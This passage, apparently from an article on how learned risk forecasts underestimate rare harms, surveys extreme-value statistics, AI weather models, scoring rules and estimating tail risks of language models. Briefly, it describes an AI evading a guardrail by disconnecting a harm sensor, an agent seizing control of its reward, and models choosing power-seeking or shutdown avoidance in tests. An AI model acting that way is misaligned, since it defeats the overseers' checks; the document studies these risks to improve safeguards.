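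Expert judgment could reduce the uncertainty about outcomes missing from the data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. For the other patients, it evaluates models against clinicians' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are imperfect, but they provide some information about cases with no recorded outcome.

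### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Even when the data include an entry for harm, a learner must work out what the entry means. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses that agree about all other observations. Under the first, the entry is 1 when harm has occurred, and under the second, it is 1 when harm has been recorded. While the recording process works, both hypotheses predict the same data and their odds stay at the prior odds, so even a long and perfectly accurate record gives the learner no reason to prefer the first.

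When recording fails, the data favour the second hypothesis. Suppose an accident happens while the sensor is disconnected, so the entry stays at 0. If the first hypothesis gave a missing report a 1% chance and the second gave it a 99% chance, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of 99. Three such accidents shift them by a factor of nearly a million. The learner then expects almost no "harm" from an action that disconnects the sensor and causes an accident, and a guardrail that relies on this forecast would approve the action. An AI system trying to get past the guardrail could search for such actions.

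The second hypothesis correctly describes how the entries arise, so the problem is not caused by misspecification. Adding more hypotheses would not remove it, and more data of the same kind would make the learner more confident in the wrong meaning. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, found the same ambiguity in an idealised agent that learns its goal from rewards. The agent may conclude that its goal is for the reward itself to be sent, and "no observation can refute that". It then has an incentive to take control of the reward.

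Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is to keep both hypotheses and act on the more cautious one. Their guardrail can use every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that hypothesis and all more probable ones. The probability that both hypotheses stay in this group for as long as recording never fails approaches one as α approaches zero. If tampering with the record also counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

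This protects against deliberate tampering better than against accidents. When a sensor breaks by itself, the odds shift even though there was no proposed action to block. It also relies on the two hypotheses making the same predictions about everything else. If the first fits unrelated data worse by 0.0005 nats per observation, and the two start with equal odds, the first drops out of the group after about 28,000 observations on average, even with α set to one in a million.

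In their later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues separate what sources report from what is true. Most sources appear in the data as "this source asserted X", while "X is true" is a separate, unobserved variable that the learner must consider as an explanation. A guardrail can then estimate whether harm will occur rather than whether anyone will report it. Having several sources helps, because one fact can explain why a sensor, a hospital and a witness all report an accident. Bengio and colleagues assume that such factual explanations will tend to dominate the posterior because they are simpler and apply across many contexts, but they say this needs to be checked empirically. They also accept that a model might have learned things it can't express in these statements, so asking about harm in the right form may not reveal everything it has learned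 about harm.

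## Has this happened with real models?

Standard flood models have fitted ordinary years well but given a later disaster almost no probability. Current AI weather models also underestimate some extremes, but their measured errors are much smaller. Several of these errors have causes other than a wrong set of hypotheses.

### Two Caribbean disasters

In 1998, Hurricane Mitch sent about 4,031 million cubic metres of water into Lake Managua in Nicaragua, more than double the previous record. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) fitted two families of distributions to the lake's largest monthly volume in each of the 64 earlier years with data, then calculated how often a flood like Mitch's would occur under each family.

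The wider of the two is the *generalized extreme value* (GEV) family. It puts the probability that a year's maximum is at most z at

G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the shape. There is a theoretical reason to use this family. Take the largest of many observations that depend on one another only weakly. If its distribution, after suitable shifting and rescaling, approaches a limit as the number of observations grows, that limit belongs to the GEV family, apart from trivial cases. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with a tail index of 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives a distribution with an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero, we get the *Gumbel* family,

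G(z) = exp{ −exp[ −(z − μ)/σ ] },

whose tail shrinks exponentially. Analysts have often used the Gumbel family alone, partly from tradition and partly because the maxima of many well-known distributions approach it.

The best-fitting GEV distribution for Lake Managua had a ξ of 0.21, and its log-likelihood over all 64 years was 2.2 nats higher than that of the best-fitting Gumbel, or about 0.03 nats per year. (The GEV family includes the Gumbel, so it can't fit worse, and even an unnecessary extra parameter gains about half a nat on average.) But Mitch's *return period*, which is one divided by the annual probability of an event at least that large, is 916 years under the GEV fit and 823,570 years under the Gumbel fit.

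The difference comes from extrapolation. Under the Gumbel fit, a 1,000-year flood is 626 million cubic metres larger than a 100-year flood, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds about the same amount. Under the GEV fit, the 1,000-year flood is 1,917 million cubic metres larger than the 100-year flood, and each further tenfold drop adds more than the one before.

The second disaster was in Vargas, Venezuela, in December 1999. More than 410 mm of rain fell in a day, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that earlier estimates from simple methods had given no particular cause for concern. The table shows the return periods, in years, that Sisson and colleagues give for both events. "Best fit" means maximum likelihood, and "Bayesian" means an average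 over the posterior for the parameters.

| Model | Mitch, Lake Managua | 1999 rainfall, Vargas |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best fit | 823,570 | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, Bayesian | 343,042 | 2,170,000 |
| GEV, best fit | 916 | 4,280 |
| GEV, Bayesian | 311 | 660 |

Both places attracted attention because a disaster had happened there, and a large enough collection of rain gauges will always record some rare events. That could explain an event with a return period of 4,280 years, but hardly one with a return period of 17.6 million years. Ten thousand independent gauges with 50 years of records each would have about a 3% chance of recording even one such event.

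### A wrong family or too little data?

Averaging over the parameters shortened every estimated return period, by factors of 2.4 to 8, because the parameter values that make extremes more likely contribute most to the average probability. At Lake Managua, for example, the shape parameter ξ had a standard error of 0.11. With the location and scale fixed, raising ξ by that amount cuts Mitch's return period to about 250 years, while lowering it by the same amount raises the return period to about 10,000. Averaging the two probabilities gives a return period of about 490 years.

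Changing the family mattered much more, by factors of 900 to 4,100. The Gumbel estimates might be so extreme because the records are short or because the family is wrong. To separate these explanations, suppose the fitted GEV distribution for Lake Managua were exactly true, so that a flood like Mitch happens once in 916 years. From Sisson and colleagues' published estimates, we calculate that the nearest Gumbel distribution would diverge from it by about 0.05 nats per year and would give Mitch a return period of roughly 700,000 years. Unlimited data would therefore leave the Gumbel estimate almost as wrong.

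More data would also remove the extra caution. The posterior narrows as observations accumulate, so the Bayesian Gumbel estimate would rise from 343,042 years towards 700,000. Losing this caution does no harm if the family is right, because the estimate is approaching the truth, but if the family is wrong, the learner becomes less cautious without becoming more accurate.

The Gumbel's error resembles that of a learner that considers only normal distributions. In the running example, the learner settled on the optimistic hypothesis even though a cautious one was available, but at Lake Managua the data slightly favoured the family with the heavier tail. A learner that considered both families would have been well protected. If each had half of the posterior, Mitch's return period would be about 620 years, because the GEV family would supply nearly all of the averaged probability. The learner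 would also eventually reject the Gumbel family, although at 0.05 nats per year it would take about 90 years on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 against it.

Neither family fully accounted for the extreme rainfall in Vargas. Coles and Pericchi also used daily rainfall instead of only each year's maximum, and allowed for two seasons with different extremes. Without using the 1999 event, these changes reduced its estimated return period to about 130 years, or about a one-in-three chance of such an event in 50 years. Sisson and colleagues later let the number of seasons vary. The posterior probability of a single season was practically zero, and the return period hardly changed. However, these analysts chose their models after the disaster, and someone working in 1998 might not have made the same choices.

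Süveges and Davison (2012), in *A case study of a “Dragon-King”*, blame the Venezuelan failure on standard models that described the tail inaccurately and handled clusters of rare events badly. The storm lasted from 14 to 16 December, so treating its days as unrelated misses part of the danger. Sisson and colleagues mention that one day of extreme rain during the storm broke the recording equipment, so nobody recorded the next day's extreme.

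Designing for the cautious models' estimates can be expensive. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, which had 35 years of annual maxima, the estimated 100-year daily rainfall ranges from 232 mm with the best Gumbel fit to 416 mm with the Bayesian GEV. For the 1,000-year rainfall, the range is 312 mm to 1,404 mm. The estimate of ξ was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20, so the data gave little basis for choosing between the two families. Sisson and colleagues admit that it is easy for them to recommend the cautious estimate, since they don't have to pay for structures designed to withstand it. Hydrologists had also told them that such extreme rainfall might be physically impossible. Cutting the distribution off at a maximum would deal with that objection, but they advise against it unless the maximum is known.

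### Weather models that never saw a strong cyclone

AI weather models are neural networks that learn to forecast from past weather, mostly without using the equations of atmospheric physics. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. For safety, we want to know how such a network forecasts a storm stronger than any in its training data.

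Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by retraining the weather model FourCastNet. They deleted every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. (Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure.) This removed about a quarter of the data, including almost all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. As a control, they trained another version after deleting the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong cyclones. Two further versions left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. With the full dataset, this made five training sets, and they trained five networks on each.

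They then made forecasts for 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The control networks and those trained on all the data predicted the fall in pressure fairly well but somewhat underestimated the storms. The networks that had never seen a strong tropical cyclone predicted that the pressure would barely fall below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 began at 970. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet they forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the other versions, and nothing in their forecasts indicated the error.

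This is a real example of good average performance alongside a serious underestimate, but the cause was missing data. Every version had the same architecture, and in the control, losing a quarter of the data did little harm by itself. The networks failed when the data lacked one kind of event, just as records of light traffic couldn't show how a bridge would respond to a heavy lorry.

Networks trained without one ocean's strong cyclones could often learn about them from another ocean's. Those trained without strong cyclones from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted intensification for every Category 5 storm tested in the ocean they had missed. For three of 13 Western Pacific storms, the network trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as one trained on everything. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though they stayed in all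 the training sets and had similarly low pressures. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how tropical and other storms work.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI models that forecast extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the maximum for the region in their training data. They probably succeeded because their global training data included similar events elsewhere. The paper also describes a small 2019 experiment in which Scher and Messori trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple set of chaotic equations. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data covered all of the system's behaviour, but performed very badly on any part that they removed from the data.

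### Record-breaking weather

Real weather goes beyond the training data even when no one has deleted storms from it. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a place was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

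The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES forecast the records better at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

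Another explanation, however, is that these AI models give a single forecast and learned mainly by minimising squared error or a similar average error. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising log loss among normal distributions whose width is fixed in advance. A model trained this way can get the average right without learning anything about the tail.

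Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if we check it only when a record occurs. Suppose the true distribution of tomorrow's temperature is normal, with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the local record is 40°C. When the temperature beats the record, the correct mean forecast of 38°C is too low by 2.4°C on average. If we look only at temperatures above 41°C, it is too low by 3.3°C on average. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though the forecaster knows the exact distribution. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that growing errors therefore don't prove that AI models can't extrapolate.

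Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem, so they also compared cases in which both models had forecast a record. HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 at a coarser resolution, the result for temperature depended on which data they treated as the truth. The AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against its own starting conditions. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever data they used.

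### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

A fairer test uses *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. The share of forecasts in which an event happens estimates its probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physical ensemble. The comparison used temperatures over land in 2022 and took HRES's starting conditions as the truth. It also included a version of the physical ensemble with its errors corrected statistically using forecasts from earlier years.

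| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast | Observed records divided by predicted records |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The last column covers forecasts three days ahead, and a value above 1 means the model gave records too little probability overall. The AI ensembles were close to 1, while the original physical ensemble underestimated the frequency of records by about a third. The corrected version, which uses normal distributions, overestimated it by almost 40%. So a wide enough normal distribution can give too much probability to an extreme event that isn't too far from its mean.

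The results again depended on which data the forecasts were checked against. Only 317,268 heat records appeared in both ERA5 and the HRES starting conditions, about half of those in ERA5 and 40% of those in the HRES data. The AI ensembles' advantage on records was inconsistent when measured against ERA5, but data from 5,778 weather stations supported it. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, while the physical ensemble missed 62–63%. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on what AI models can extrapolate to, but show that any such limits didn't make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physical ensemble.

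Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on events further beyond the records. For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physical ensemble in overall score generally grew as the threshold rose. In two-day forecasts of heat two local standard deviations above the old record, two of the AI ensembles underestimated the probability by about a third, while the other two overestimated it by more than a factor of two. The physical ensemble overestimated it by a factor of eight, although part of this could reflect differences between its climate and that of ERA5, which served as the truth. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and many may belong to the same heatwaves. Results for wind were more mixed.

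These errors are tiny compared with the Gumbel's, but we can't learn much from them about events as unlikely as those in the running example. An ensemble of 64 forecasts isn't enough to distinguish a model that gives an event a chance of one in 10,000 from one that gives it a chance of one in a billion, because in either case usually none of the forecasts would include the event. The comparisons mostly concern extremes that were already fairly likely given the weather a few days earlier.

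AI forecasts of tropical cyclones come closer to harm blindness. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. It also had a better overall score around the storms, but it underestimated their strongest winds, as GenCast did. The physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference winds on average. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the AI models were trained on ERA5 before their final training on newer data. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that ERA5 may still influence them. If so, training on more ERA5 data would not correct the error.

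Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers, excluding preprints, and conclude that physical models are still best at predicting the size of very intense events and record-breaking weather. They also note that almost all tests on record-breaking weather used models trained with squared error, and they call for more work on ensembles. Results from Wessel and colleagues and from Van Velthoven and colleagues weaken the conclusion for heat, but much less for wind.

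### Simulating events too rare to observe

AI weather models take little compute to run, so researchers can also use them to simulate far more weather than anyone has observed. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, 2026) reports simulated heatwaves hotter than those that occurred. Over nearly a third of the world's land area, they were well outside the range of traditional forecasts. A learned model can therefore produce extremes beyond the observed values, but it may not produce them at the right frequency.

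*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) combines such simulations with the statistics of extremes and obtains narrow uncertainty ranges for very unlikely events. But a huge simulation only removes uncertainty about what the model predicts, so if the model gives extreme events the wrong probabilities, the estimates will be precise but wrong. The paper warns that a model trained on one period may not generalise to conditions absent from that period.

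Training can affect the tail even when the architecture stays the same. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) describes a network that imitates a climate model. It matched the most extreme values well overall but modestly underestimated those for humidity and wind speed. The paper attributes the larger errors further into the tail to the weaker training signal from rarer events. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) reports more accurate tails after changing how training samples the data and weights different errors. This suggests some underestimates come from how a network learns rather than from what it can represent.

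When no training data reach far enough into the tail, however, the model needs some assumption to extrapolate beyond them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) argues that the theory behind the GEV family can supply fairly mild assumptions that let a network learn about the largest events from moderately large ones. As with the Caribbean floods, the estimates will depend on whether those assumptions hold.

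### Rare sequences in language models

Language models are closer than weather models to the learners in Berk's theorem, because their basic training minimises log loss. With enough data and successful training, a language model should approach the nearest distribution it can represent, as a posterior often does. But it is a single fit and doesn't keep a probability for each alternative hypothesis. Its errors can show what happens when a learner settles on one distribution, but not how much averaging over several would protect the learner.

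Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a language model's errors on rare sentences are hard to measure. LeBrun and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using a language model trained on real text to define an artificial language. Because they could calculate the exact probability of any sequence in that language, they could train new models on it and compare the models' probabilities with the true ones.

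The new models underestimated the probability of sequences from the language, especially rarer ones. This held for both Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network. The models also tended to give too much probability to rare sequences that the experimenters had altered to be ill-formed.

Any imperfect model must, on average, underestimate the log probability of sequences from the true distribution, because KL divergence is never negative. But the underestimate doesn't have to grow as sequences get rarer, so the finding that it does is informative.

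A wrong set of hypotheses is probably not the main cause. Since a Transformer defined the artificial language, a similar Transformer with enough capacity could represent the true distribution exactly. Limited data or imperfect training could explain why the new Transformers didn't find it.

A model that underestimates rare sequences also doesn't necessarily underestimate a rare event. Many sequences might describe the same accident, and the model could give some too little probability and others too much. A guardrail needs their total probability, which could be too low, too high or about right.

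## Can scores and tests reveal the error?

The usual way to test a forecaster is to average its log loss over fresh data. This would not reveal the optimistic hypothesis's error, because that hypothesis has a lower expected log loss than the cautious one and should beat it by about 95 nats on 100,000 observations. A test that counts only harmful events can find the error, but the number of trials it needs grows as harm gets rarer.

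### What no proper score can detect

Replacing log loss with another proper scoring rule does not guarantee that the score will reveal a wrong tail. *Proper scoring rules*, which include log loss, grade probability forecasts so that the expected penalty is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, for any true distribution G, any proper score with finite expected values, and any distribution F with a heavier tail than G, there are forecasts with a tail as heavy as F's whose expected score is as close as we like to G's.

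The proof uses a mixture, as the earlier argument about tails and KL divergence did. Let the forecast M give weight λ to F and weight 1 − λ to G, and write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecast A when the outcomes follow B. Because the score is proper, M does at least as well as G when the outcomes follow M, and F does at least as well as M when they follow F. Combining these two facts gives

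S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty for using M instead of the truth vanishes as λ shrinks, even though F still determines M's tail.

Here the forecast's tail is too heavy. Harm blindness is the opposite error, a tail that is too light, but a similar argument applies. If the truth is M and the forecaster reports G, the excess penalty is at most λ · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)], which also vanishes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using many scores together doesn't help either.

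Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, point out that the same mixture argument applies even to the variance. Mixing in a tiny share of very spread-out values can raise a distribution's variance to any level while hardly changing its expected score. If that share is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 observations comes from the spread-out part, and then no method could detect it from the data alone. They still consider average scores useful for extremes, unless the only question is how the distribution behaves at infinity.

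The theorem also doesn't rule out checking the forecast probability of one fixed event, such as a flood above a given level. Mixing a share λ of another distribution into a forecast changes the probability of any one event by at most λ, so a forecast can't keep a fixed error about that event while its expected score approaches the best possible. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the level that only one outcome in 1,000 exceeds, are easier to assess than the tail's limiting shape.

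This kind of check is very effective against the optimistic hypothesis, which puts the probability of harm at one in a billion. After 20,000 observations with two catastrophes, the learner's odds in favour of the hypothesis are about 170 million to 1. But if that probability of harm were right, the chance of seeing two or more catastrophes would be about one in five billion. Counting catastrophes exposes the error because the hypothesis can no longer make up for it by describing ordinary data better.

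### How many trials it takes

Suppose we run n independent trials and no harm occurs. If the true risk per trial is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without harm, or almost six years at one trial a minute.

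Even a system that is safe enough may fail such a test. If its true risk is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without harm. One harmful event raises the upper limit on the risk to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further harm.

The trials also have to be representative. If they leave out the one context where harm is likely, the limit of 3/n doesn't apply to actual use, however large n is. Even with a representative sample, the limit applies only to the average risk, which can be low even when the risk in a rare context is high.

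It is much easier to show that a forecast is too low than to show that a risk is tiny. In the running example, 30,000 trials give a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe, and one would discredit a forecast of one in a billion. But if none occurs, the testers have shown only that the risk is probably below one in 10,000.

### Grading only the disasters

If we grade forecasters only on the disasters that happened, because most observations contain none, we reward those who always warn. When harm occurs, a forecast that gave it probability q has a log loss of −ln q. If we count only these losses, the best strategy is to forecast harm with certainty every time.

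Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the effect in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated cases. The outcomes follow a normal distribution whose mean changes from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows each case's distribution, and the unconditional forecaster knows only the distribution of all outcomes together. The extremist also knows each case's distribution but shifts every forecast up by 2.5 times the standard deviation of all outcomes.

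| Forecaster | Average log loss, all cases | Average log loss, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Among the highest outcomes, the extremist scores better than a forecaster who knows the exact distribution. This can also happen with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a model whose parameters and volatility change over time had a lower log loss than a simpler model with constant volatility, 0.83 against 1.04. But on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simpler model had the lower loss, 1.63 against 2.02. Selecting cases by outcome also complicated comparisons of weather models on record-breaking days.

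Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this problem. For example, we could collect every action that a guardrail assigned a 1% to 2% probability of harm and count how many caused harm. If the forecasts are right, the share should be between 1% and 2%, apart from chance. The guardrail would have to let those actions through for us to observe their outcomes.

### Scores that concentrate on the tail

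A score can emphasize extreme outcomes and remain proper if it still counts every case. The *censored log score* does this by treating all outcomes up to a threshold r as the same outcome. Let f be the forecast's density and F(r) the probability it gives to staying at or below r. The loss for an outcome y is then

- −ln f(y) if y is above r
- −ln F(r) if y is at or below r.

A forecaster who always warns is now penalized whenever nothing happens. With r at the level that 5% of outcomes exceed, the perfect forecaster in the simulation had an average loss of 0.16, the unconditional forecaster 0.20 and the extremist 2.2.

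The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)* is an alternative that doesn't use densities. For each level z above r, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, subtracts 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. It then integrates these squares over all z above r. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

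A related score, the *conditional log score*, is unsuitable for detecting harm blindness. It divides f(y) by the forecast probability of exceeding r and ignores outcomes below r. As *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) explains, this score determines the tail density only up to a constant factor. A forecast that makes every extreme outcome 100,000 times too unlikely would therefore get a perfect score.

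Censoring the data in the running example, so that we record only whether a catastrophe happened, would reverse the result. The cautious hypothesis would then lead by an average of 0.00105 nats per observation. After 20,000 observations with two catastrophes, it would lead by 21 nats, or odds of more than a billion to one.

*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) credits de Punder and colleagues with showing that the censored log score is the natural way to restrict log loss to a region while keeping it strictly proper. The same construction works for other scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes the general method of censoring the forecast in the same way as the observation and then applying the original score. Two forecasts that differ only inside the censored region get the same score, so the method suits someone who has already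 decided which outcomes matter.

None of these scores can make up for disasters missing from the data. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the censored score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above it, and the forecast that puts the least there scores best. In the running example, the optimistic hypothesis would score one nat better after 10,000 observations without a catastrophe. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in simulated samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a normal distribution with an equal mixture of that normal distribution and the true one. The mixture is the better forecast under any proper score, but as the threshold rose, tests based on the censored score and the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favoured the normal distribution.

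They also found that weighting gave little benefit in general. When one of two forecasts is the truth, a theorem of Neyman and Pearson implies that the ordinary likelihood ratio distinguishes them at least as well as any other test with the same rate of false alarms, so discarding detail about ordinary outcomes can only lose information. But the theorem doesn't apply when both forecasts are false, as they are in the running example.

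### Checking the tail against what happened

Scores rank forecasts against each other, so the best-scoring forecast may still be bad. *Calibration* compares a forecast directly with the outcomes, and Allen and colleagues extend it to extremes. Their definition of *tail calibration* requires two conditions to hold as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible outcome.

One part concerns how often extremes occur. The share of outcomes above t, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding t, should approach 1. The figure of 1.48 for the physical weather ensemble's heat records was a ratio of this kind. The other part concerns how severe the extremes are. For each outcome above t, we calculate

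Z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

where F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than y. This is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast distribution above t. If the forecast describes severity correctly, the values of Z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, extremes are worse than forecast.

A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. The optimistic hypothesis describes the details of a catastrophe as well as the cautious one does, so a severity check would not distinguish them, but the ratio for occurrence is 100,000. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster with the opposite problem. Each outcome follows an exponential distribution with a randomly drawn rate, and the forecaster uses another rate drawn independently in the same way. On average, the forecasts give exactly the right probability of exceeding every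 threshold. But the largest outcomes usually occur when the rate is very low, and the forecaster doesn't know when that is, so the forecasts greatly underestimate the size of those outcomes.

They show that ordinary calibration doesn't generally imply tail calibration, and they provide diagnostic plots and apply them to European rainfall forecasts. Their strictest version of tail calibration requires the two conditions to hold given the forecast itself, so that errors in different cases can't cancel out.

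The definition concerns a limit that no data set reaches. With 10,000 independent observations and a threshold that one in 100 exceeds, we expect 100 exceedances, enough to estimate the ratio for occurrence to within about 10%. At a threshold that one in 10,000 exceeds, we expect only one. Estimates at higher thresholds depend on extrapolation.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Extrapolation is easier if each trial shows how close it came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, use this to predict failures that never occur in testing. A language model's answers are random, so a query that gets a refusal nearly every time may have a small probability p of getting a harmful answer. The method estimates p for each test query and extrapolates from the largest values:

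1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries exceeds each one.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of ψ.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n to predict the worst query among n.

If the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻¹² and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁹, the logarithm of p has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter. The line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would have a p of about 10⁻⁵.

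The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method was too low in 72% because it fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so the middle of the distribution determines the predicted tail.

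In a second set of tests, a model answered multiple-choice questions by choosing between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer would most need the forecast when no test query had pushed that probability above 0.5, and in those cases the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

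The main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. The method also requires the fitted line to stay straight well beyond the data, and their largest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude.

### Later tests of the method

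It is hard to estimate p when harmful answers are very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate it using *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples is an unbiased estimate of p. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

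A small change in the wording of one harmful question raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original questions probably appeared in both groups, and because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

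*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gave the line-fitting method a harder test, using real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They separate several sources of error. Chance affects every model's forecast in the same way, apart from scale, and tends to make the forecast too high when shares are estimated with the usual method. The forecast tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, and it can be far too low if the test misses a rare kind of dangerous prompt. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They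 also prove that if test and deployment prompts come from different distributions, the error can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, however small the KL divergence between the two distributions.

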